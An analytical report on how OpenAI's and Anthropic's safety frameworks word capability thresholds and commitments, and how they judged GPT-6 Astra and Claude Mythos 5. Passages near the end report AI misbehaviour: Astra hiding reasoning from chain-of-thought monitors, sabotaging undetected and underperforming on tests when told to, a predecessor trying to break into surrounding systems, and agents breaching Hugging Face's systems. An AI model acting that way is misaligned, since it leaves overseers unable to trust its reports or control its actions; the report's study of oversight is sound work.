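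OpenAI's summary of the Critical threshold is looser than the threshold's actual wording. OpenAI first placed a model at this level in September 2026, and its *Path to Astra* explained that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". A model that needs a person's help twice in a long operation would fit this description, but it would arguably not be working "without human intervention". The summary also omits "critical systems" and "all severity levels". Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI only simplified the wording for the public or whether its staff had the looser version in mind.

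This choice has large consequences, because at Critical OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Yet part of the difference between the two levels is that the targets are "reasonably hardened" at High and "hardened" at Critical.

The link to severe harm is also weaker at the High level. There, OpenAI is concerned that automation would multiply existing cyberattacks and give attackers an advantage over defenders. That is plausible, but the company does not explain how it would lead to harm on the scale it calls severe. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by an outside critic, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, "especially for cyber". The critic adds that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves, so readers have to look in the reports OpenAI publishes with its models.

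### How fast is dangerously fast?

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because new dangers might then appear faster than a company could study them. These thresholds contain more numbers than the others.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps as much as giving every researcher at the company a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator, which OpenAI calls leading because it could appear before progress speeds up, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that AI causes a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the calendar time it took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

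Calendar time is easy to measure, but deciding what counts as a generation takes judgment. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to its o3 model, and there is no agreed way to tell whether a later step is equally large. The pace must also last for "several months". If that means three months, the company would have made about 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before it met this indicator. OpenAI would have to rely on the leading indicator for an earlier warning, and that indicator depends on what "superhuman" means.

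Anthropic also has two alternative thresholds, one of which is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, an AI workforce costing $5 billion would qualify. The cost is measurable, but the company is unlikely to test full replacement by having all its researchers stop work.

Anthropic's other alternative is "dramatic acceleration", which it defines as double the rate of progress in its models' overall capabilities. It explains the arithmetic in a footnote. Suppose a company in a normal year uses 3 times as much computing power as the year before and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient. The combined effect is the same as using 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, and since yearly gains multiply, the result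 is 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18.

This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power still grew threefold, reaching 81 would require the company to make its algorithms 27 times as efficient in a single year, a gain that normally takes three years (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). Anthropic warns against confusing the two kinds of doubling, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

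OpenAI's lagging indicator is higher still. With the same illustrative baseline, a full year of progress at five times the normal rate would have the effect of multiplying computing power by 59,049 (9 to the fifth power). The comparison is rough because OpenAI measures from its own progress in 2024 and requires the pace to last only several months. Even so, a company could go well past Anthropic's acceleration threshold without coming near OpenAI's lagging indicator.

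Anthropic's threshold also requires the new rate to be double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose the fastest earlier rate was ninefold growth a year, but the easy discoveries have run out and the company would now expect only fivefold. Doubling a rate means fitting two years of growth into one, so double the expected rate would be 5 × 5 = 25-fold a year. The threshold would still be 9 × 9 = 81-fold, because the new rate must meet both conditions.

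Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it does not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools only make up for a slowdown that would otherwise have happened, keeping overall progress constant. The company reasons that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that progress may simply continue at the same rate. In that case, researchers would depend heavily on AI even though the threshold had not been crossed. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

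Evidence can also fall almost exactly at the threshold. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in previous years. Researchers estimate that greater use of AI in research could explain about 80% of the acceleration. Someone has to decide whether "certain tasks" represent overall capabilities and whether "about twice" is enough. Anthropic requires only that automation be a "plausible" cause of a substantial part of the doubling.

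Anthropic need not wait for the doubling to happen, because the threshold covers a rate that it can "observe or expect". In November 2026, the company determined that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, according to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

### A trial of "meaningful uplift"

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested uplift in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet on tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

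Among the novices with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people compared with five. The researchers also used a statistical model to combine the results of the separate tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from reducing success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

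OpenAI's High threshold requires "meaningful" help. No developer has said which trial results would count as meaningful, so whether a model meets the threshold depends on how someone interprets that word.

| Possible reading of "meaningful uplift" | Result in the trial | Has the model reached the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| More novices complete the whole sequence | 5.2% against 6.6% | No |
| The best estimate per task is an increase of at least a quarter | 1.4 times | Yes |
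| The best estimate per task is at least a doubling | 1.4 times | No |
| The data rule out the possibility that AI made no difference | Range includes 1 | No |
| The data cannot rule out a doubling | Range extends to 2.62 | Yes |

Completing the whole sequence is the outcome closest to the danger, since an attacker who fails at one essential step has no weapon. But so few people finished that two more successes among the novices with AI would have raised their rate to about 7.8%, above the other group's. The per-task estimate uses more of the data, but it deserves less confidence because the researchers calculated it after the trial and it was not their main planned comparison.

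Weak evidence has opposite effects under the last two readings. A smaller trial usually gives a wider range of uncertainty. That makes it easier to release a model without safeguards if the developer has to add them only after proving that the model helps, but it makes release harder if the developer must rule out substantial help. The second, more cautious reading gives companies a reason to pay for larger trials, though it could also lead them to restrict models that turn out to be harmless.

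The result is out of date because the trial used AI models from mid-2025, and later ones may help novices more. The trial also gave participants a laboratory, which an attacker would have to find.

### Does the test measure the danger?

Even a large trial with a clear result might measure the wrong thing. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A written exam on road signs can show that someone knows the signs, but it is a poor test of whether they can drive. Similarly, a model might answer biology questions perfectly and still be little use to a novice whose cell cultures keep dying.

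OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for both biological and chemical weapons, but the company prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. It does so on the grounds that biological weapons could do more damage. This is a sensible use of limited testing time, but a model that is stronger in chemistry than in biology could look safer than it is.

Critics made the construct-validity objection to an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, so it does not fully apply to the current one. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance. The company dropped them in October 2024 because they might miss new risks or be "overly conservative relative to the actual threshold of concern". It now relies on a broader argument about what its models can do, so one badly chosen benchmark is less likely to determine whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold.

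The objection still applies to the evidence used in that argument. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several tests, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough to show that a model has crossed a biosafety threshold, or how test scores translate into risk. If every test uses written questions, adding more such tests won't show whether a novice can do the laboratory work. Dropping fixed tests also makes a developer's judgement harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

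## How does vague wording weaken a commitment?

A commitment binds a developer only if someone could name an action that would break it. Seven features of the published frameworks make such an action hard to name. Each leaves the developer discretion at a different step between defining the harm and deciding what to do about a model, so fixing one does little about the others.

### A harm without a size

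Anthropic reserves its policy for "the most severe potential harms" to keep it focused on its central measures, but sets no minimum level of harm. If a new model could help someone poison 200 people, the company could count this as catastrophic or leave it out without contradicting its definition.

Defining severe harm with a numerical threshold doesn't guarantee good decisions, but it makes them easier to challenge. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, such as the use of its models for political manipulation, from the Preparedness Framework. It explained that the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not meet it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change, which made mandatory testing for disinformation a voluntary consideration. Critics can use OpenAI's own definition to dispute the decision, by arguing that manipulation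 could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They could not do this if a company dropped a risk for not being "severe" without defining the word.

### A size without a probability

OpenAI specifies how large a harm must be to count as severe and promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but it doesn't specify how unlikely that harm must be.

Two developers could both define severe harm as an event that kills 1,000 people, and both promise to sufficiently minimise the risk, while privately accepting very different chances of such an event.

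| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance it accepts | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 1,000 × 1/100 = 10 | 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one such event in ten years | About 9.6% | About 0.01% |

Developer A accepts a thousand times as much risk as Developer B, but their published commitments are identical.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had the same gap. Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready. Almost any delay could count as acting "promptly", and almost any level of risk could count as "acceptable".

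The Frontier Model Forum gives developers' main reason for not stating a risk limit, which is that they lack the failure records other industries use to calculate risk. That is a good reason to distrust any precise estimate of a model's risk, but a weaker reason for not stating a limit, because a company can decide how much risk it would accept before it knows how much its model poses. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company already sets a limit in practice when it chooses its safeguards.

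### Verbs that leave a choice

According to Stelling and colleagues, most of the twelve frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A developer that says it "may consider" a pause keeps its word whether it pauses, only discusses pausing, or never raises the subject. "As appropriate" also leaves the developer to decide whether a step is needed, although it sounds firmer.

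A company can say it "will" do something and still leave itself a choice by attaching conditions that it judges itself. OpenAI writes that it "will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models", but only if it deems that a release warrants deeper testing and if outside evaluation is "available and feasible". OpenAI judges all three conditions, so it could release every model without an outside evaluation and still keep this commitment.

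The same document is much firmer about automated tests, which "every covered model undergoes" before deployment. Releasing a single covered model without those tests would be a breach. But OpenAI still has some latitude over which models count as "covered". The term applies to a model with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. In unclear cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, decides.

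Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. A small update to a model doesn't need a laboratory trial that takes months, and a rigid list of tests would soon include useless ones. This is a better argument for discretion over which tests to run than over whether to pause, because a company that has found a risk it cannot control has already made the judgement that required discretion.

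### Safeguards to be specified later

Before 2026, Anthropic's policy described tiers of safeguards called AI Safety Levels and committed the company to stronger ones as models became more dangerous. The company put ASL-3 protections into use. For more capable models, it referred to "ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards", but Williams and Freund write in their GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that these "were never clearly defined".

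If a developer promises to meet a standard that hasn't been written, it can wait until it needs the standard and then write one that it already meets. Outsiders also cannot judge in advance whether the safeguards would be strong enough, or whether the company could afford them. Williams and Freund give an idea of how strong the security part of ASL-4 would be by connecting it with RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop even states from stealing a model's weights. But they also report that Anthropic has since found some of its commitments prohibitively costly to meet alone. If the company had worked out the details earlier, it might have discovered this before others came to rely on the promise.

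Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer mentions the ASL-4 standards. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic came to see it as "overly rigid" to specify safeguards for distant levels of ability. In the current version, Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about the tests or safeguards it will need. It hopes its recommendations will become more specific over time.

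OpenAI has not written the safeguards for its Critical level, and it promises to halt development at that level "until we have specified safeguards and security controls". This is strict as written, because work cannot continue without a standard. But OpenAI would have to write the standard while an expensive model sat idle, which is a bad time to decide how demanding it should be. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework two weeks before it placed its Astra model at that level in September 2026.

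Safeguards for the High level are more definite, especially for security. OpenAI lists security practices that it "will require", such as multi-factor authentication and regular independent audits. For safeguards against misuse, it gives only examples, not "a definitive checklist", explaining that many of these techniques need more research. A fixed list could commit OpenAI to methods that attackers have learned to defeat, but it could have committed to a result instead, such as a maximum rate at which expert testers get around a model's refusals.

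### Comparisons with competitors

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them. OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune reported that critics objected to this line.

OpenAI must meet several conditions before it reduces its safeguards in response to a competitor. It must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that its own change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to support that claim. These conditions rule out a secret reduction but allow a large one, because the least careful competitor sets the minimum. If that company had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could keep only slightly more,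 provided it judged the extra risk not meaningful.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't commit to announcing this routine comparison, so an ordinary judgement that the safeguards are sufficient could lower the standard without an announcement.

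When several companies apply the word "meaningfully" separately, it leaves room for what the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 10% from existing tools, and five developers each have a new model that would add one percentage point. Each developer compares its one point with the 14 points from everyone else and judges its own share small. All five release their models, and the yearly chance rises to about 15%, an increase of about half.

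The same numbers show why developers want such clauses. If one of the five held its model back, the total would fall only from about 15% to about 14%, and that developer might lose its customers to the other four. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This concern is reasonable, but it depends on Anthropic's belief that it is one of the careful developers, and all five developers in the example could believe that about themselves.

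The clause that lets Anthropic loosen its restrictions grew broader over time. Williams and Freund trace it to the first version of the policy, which allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, it was enough that a competitor would pass one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was on track to do so imminently, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that it would then press the US government for regulation. Because the clause was in a footnote, many readers thought the commitments were unconditional, though all were conditional in principle.

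Williams and Freund also point out that a company that wanted to use the clause would have a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. They largely accept Anthropic's argument about competition and think it was more honest to drop the pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, than to keep it and rely on the footnote. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because its marginal risk is low, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, must both approve the report that makes this case.

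Comparison with competitors can also raise standards. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and if the cost is comparable.

### The developer as its own judge

OpenAI sets some test scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached a threshold, but the determination also depends on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Safety Advisory Group makes that judgment and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and can accept or reject their advice.

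The chief executive can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. All of these checks are internal. OpenAI may ask outside experts for an opinion, but no outsider has to agree before a release.

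OpenAI has a sensible reason for using judgement, since a badly designed test can give a misleading score. The word "filibuster" suggests that the chief executive's power is also meant to stop a divided committee from blocking a decision by delaying it. But the group's instructions also favour release, because it must "strive" to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

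The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that would face the consequences. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic justified rewriting its policy by arguing that the old version gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could require costly safeguards or even a pause. Vague thresholds make this incentive more dangerous because a company can give in to it without saying anything false.

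Under Anthropic's policy, a third party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Version 3.0 required an outside review of a risk report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic had redacted it significantly. Anthropic says that since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review and approve the choice of reviewers. The company argues that wider review isn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

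### A text the developer can rewrite

OpenAI and Anthropic each call their framework a "living document". At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the chief executive decides whether to adopt them, as they do for decisions about models. A company that expects its next model to cross a threshold can therefore raise the threshold first.

Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Two of the changes affected thresholds, CB-2 in May and automated research in July, and Anthropic said both were meant to "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic (2026) says the February rewrite draws on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approach or cross thresholds that date largely from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To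 Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI says the accompanying changes to its safety practices tighten its standards.

Companies need some freedom to amend their frameworks, because a company that could never do so would be stuck with its mistakes and would probably promise very little to begin with. Publication limits this freedom, since readers can compare versions. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, and OpenAI includes a list of changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They argue that when a company publishes no record of its changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat from its commitments.

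Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. When Anthropic reviewed its compliance in 2024, it found that the most recent evaluations had finished three days late. It doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing, and concluded that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies". The delay was trivial, and the change may well have improved the tests. But the company could identify the breach only because the policy specified an interval, and its power to amend the policy allowed it to respond by lengthening that interval.

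### How the twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI measured how far the twelve frameworks fall short of practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They derived 65 weighted criteria from that practice and scored each framework on all of them. They published each of the 780 scores with quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

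Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion, was 54%.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance: who decides, and who checks | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment: safeguards | 21% | 54% | 33 |
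| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The claim that frameworks are vague because the science is young is most convincing for risk analysis, where even the best practices combined reach only 39%. It is much less convincing for governance, where companies can copy established methods from other industries or from each other. Yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores on risk tolerance were all below 25%, which suggests that the missing probability is a problem across the industry.

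The study acknowledges most of its limits. It scored documents, not conduct, so a careless company with a polished framework would score higher than a careful one with a short framework. It checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. It also notes that low scores may be natural for such a new field. A framework can score low because it omits a commitment as well as because it words one vaguely, so the totals don't measure vagueness alone. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions, including Anthropic's.

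### Does OpenAI's framework guarantee anything?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes a much stronger criticism. It uses affordance theory, which examines what an object makes easy, hard or impossible for the people who use it. For example, a low fence discourages people from crossing a lawn, while a high wall prevents them. The researchers classified the framework's clauses by whether they request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. Only clauses that demand or refuse an action leave no way around them. They applied this classification to the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

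Coggins and colleagues also compared OpenAI's framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk from the academic literature. They found that OpenAI requests evaluations in only three categories, and only for some of the risks in those. This finding is weak evidence about severe harm, because the list includes problems such as unequal performance across groups of users. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tests for bias, hallucinations and other problems outside the framework.

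Their claims about what the framework permits are more important, and they can be checked against its text.

| Claim by Coggins and colleagues | What OpenAI wrote | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The framework demands no evaluations | Every covered model "undergoes" automated tests before deployment | Not as a reading of the words, although OpenAI decides which models are covered |
| It encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities | OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no operational part | Only partly: the text allows such releases but doesn't urge them |
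| The chief executive can override safety advice | Leadership can "approve or reject" recommendations | Yes |
| The board's oversight is only a request | The board "may reverse a decision" | Mostly: the board has the power to step in but no duty to |
| The chief executive can release even more dangerous models | High models "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk | Only if the chief executive considers the safeguards sufficient, or accepts the remaining risk |

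OpenAI's framework uses words of obligation, including "must", "require" and "halt". Coggins and colleagues argue in effect that these words cannot oblige OpenAI to do anything, because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That argument would apply equally to a framework with exact numbers and no exceptions, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's wording is weak. It concerns enforcement, and the researchers did not systematically study how the framework interacts with regulation. They also examined only one company's framework.

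They also doubt the board's independence because, they say, the chief executive co-leads its safety committee. This argument needs more support. They cite OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee, which doesn't establish who led it when they wrote in September 2025.

The argument about the chief executive is stronger. Suppose the Safety Advisory Group finds that a High model's safeguards are inadequate. One chief executive agrees with the group but releases the model anyway. Another disagrees, calls the safeguards sufficient and releases it. The first appears to have broken the rule that safeguards "must" be sufficient, though they could cite the power to accept "any residual risks". The second has followed the rule. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but it may redact or summarise them, so the public might not be able to tell which had happened.

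## How have developers judged models that came near their thresholds?

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each said they could no longer show that a model was below a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Neither company claimed that its model had reached the threshold.

### "Cannot rule out"

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 protections without having established that the model had reached its threshold for CBRN weapons. That threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this capability in earlier models but could not rule it out in Opus 4. The protections combined tighter security for the model's weights with measures to block help with CBRN weapons.

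In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, as having High capability in biology. It did so without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had started preparing the month before, when it saw its models approaching the High threshold.

This precautionary formula changes the condition in a framework's if-then promise, so that the developer acts unless it can show the model is below the threshold.

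OpenAI's framework lists three options for the Safety Advisory Group after it reads the test results: find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The list is open-ended but doesn't include "cannot rule out". The phrase still fits OpenAI's general approach to testing. The company treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

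Nobody can completely rule out an ability, so the developer still has to decide how much doubt is enough to act on. That decision caused relatively little disruption in 2025, because neither company had to stop developing its model. The same doubt could cause much more disruption at OpenAI's Critical level.

### The evidence that GPT-6 Astra was Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

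The table compares the wording of both routes to Critical, exploiting unknown flaws and devising new attacks, with the evidence in *Path to Astra*.

| Wording of the threshold | Evidence OpenAI gave | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks | Closely |
| "of all severity levels" | Tests on 20 high-severity flaws, plus the attacks above | OpenAI does not discuss minor flaws |
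| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | One hardened browser and one hardened operating system | Two is a small number to call "many" |
| "without human intervention" | Astra can work "without a person guiding each step" | Experts led the assessments, and OpenAI does not explain how much they helped |
| "novel strategies for cyberattacks", carried out from start to finish | Astra broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer | OpenAI does not call this strategy novel |

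The attacks on the browser and the operating system are the strongest evidence, since they involved well-defended software and unreported flaws. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, is weaker evidence. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

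OpenAI did not explain which of the two criteria for Critical the model had met. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that two systems are not "many" and waited for more evidence. OpenAI instead read its threshold loosely and reached the more cautious result. Vague wording can therefore lead to stronger or weaker safeguards, depending on how the company reads it.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

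OpenAI had promised to halt development at Critical until it had specified safeguards "that would meet a Critical standard", but it only slowed its work on Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold, while smaller-scale training continued |
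| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra was Critical, and described what its safeguards had to achieve |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

OpenAI could fairly argue that its promise to halt did not apply until 1 September, because until then it only suspected that Astra was Critical. But its framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, and the suspicion was enough to trigger those.

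By 1 September, OpenAI considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It announced the safeguards in the same post as its determination that Astra was Critical, so it never publicly acknowledged having a Critical model without them. A developer that chooses when to make a determination therefore controls when its promise to halt begins to apply. OpenAI had restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra four days before the announcement.

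The suspicion led OpenAI to tighten its safeguards. Before 7 August, it required its new monitoring system only for training and tests in which capable models used tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools for any purpose. It also applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra, and a "significant number" of tasks were still on hold eleven days later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

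The threshold had less to do with the two-week pause, which affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in. Astra had no part in the break-in, so OpenAI would probably have paused some training even if Astra had been well below Critical.

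### Did OpenAI specify the Critical safeguards?

*Path to Astra* has a section called "Safeguards required for critical capabilities", which is the closest OpenAI came before the release to specifying the safeguards missing from its framework. It sets two goals:

- **Misuse.** Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets.
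- **Unauthorised actions by the model.** Safeguards must "rapidly detect and contain" any such actions that could cause significant real-world harm, during development as well as after release.

OpenAI also described its safeguards. Astra refuses harmful requests, and separate classifiers look for signs of abuse. During development, OpenAI encrypted copies of the model and isolated risky work from the internet. OpenAI's staff could use Astra only after it passed alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

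The missing part is a pass mark. Under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to choose "an efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, meaning how well that safeguard has to work. *Path to Astra* gives test results but not the results OpenAI required:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Published pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful cyber requests designed to get around its training | 59% | 91.5% | None |
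| Tries to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task | 56% of tests | No attempts | None |

Without a pass mark, readers can see that Astra did better than the previous model but not whether it did well enough. A refusal rate of 91.5% means 8.5% of these requests succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. The real risk could be much lower, because other safeguards might block the answer or flag the user, or higher, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure. An explicit standard would have to address both.

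OpenAI came closer to setting a standard for monitoring. During training and testing, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. An outsider with access to the records could check these times. But a model that can attack well-defended systems without guidance could do a lot of damage in an hour, so meeting these targets wouldn't prove that the safeguard was good enough. In the public version of the model, classifiers can stop suspicious activity automatically.

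By 1 September, OpenAI had described the goals and listed the safeguards, but it had not published a standard that a safeguard could fail. It kept its promise if "specified" means only describing and listing. The word more naturally means setting such a standard, because OpenAI promised safeguards that would meet "a Critical standard", and outsiders cannot check safeguards against an unpublished one. OpenAI may have set a standard internally.

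### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra with restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that a broadly available version was coming soon, but OpenAI would not give a date. Release began two days later. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and planned to extend it to more people who defend computer systems. The company warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

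The threshold therefore affected who could use the model and for what. It also led OpenAI to monitor outside customers' use of Astra whenever the model used tools, which the company said took significant computing power.

On the day of the release, OpenAI disclosed a weakness in this monitoring. Its monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

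Astra could also deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing. Determinations depend on test results, so a model that hid its abilities could appear to be below a threshold it had already crossed. This was not a problem for Astra's cyber rating, because Astra did well enough to reach the highest level, but a low score from a similar model would be less reassuring.

OpenAI replies that these failures occurred mostly when testers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break rules. The company relies mainly on the model's good behaviour and treats monitoring as a second layer. That design is reasonable, but the evidence of good behaviour is also limited. Six days after the release, the company expanded the limitations section of its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to explain that an absence of failures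 in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings", partly because the model may recognise when it is being tested.

### Mythos 5 and the threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic had reached the opposite result in June 2026. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, even though it found that the model, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

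The two statements are compatible because a model can provide significant uplift without being able to "functionally substitute" for scarce, world-leading specialists, as CB-2 requires. Suppose a well-funded team needs ten specialists and has only three. A model that lets those three work twice as fast gives the team significant uplift, but the team still lacks the knowledge of the other seven. To meet the threshold, the model would have to be able to supply that knowledge.

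The distinction is sensible in principle but would be hard to apply to a real team. If the model supplied the knowledge of four missing specialists, Anthropic would have to decide whether it had substituted for them or only helped the team. The company had also revised the wording of CB-2 in May, a month before this judgement.

The comparison with Astra shows that judging whether a model meets a threshold depends heavily on how the company interprets the threshold's wording. OpenAI declared a threshold met, although the evidence did not clearly satisfy every part of it. Anthropic applied the stricter part of its threshold, even though it had found that the model could significantly help the kind of attacker the threshold describes.

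### Risk ratings in words

Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published regular reports that rate the risk remaining after safeguards. The first, *Risk Report*, assesses how much catastrophic risk the company's models pose in several categories, given their abilities and safeguards. This is closer to what the public wants to know than whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a model with a dangerous ability may pose little risk if its safeguards are strong.

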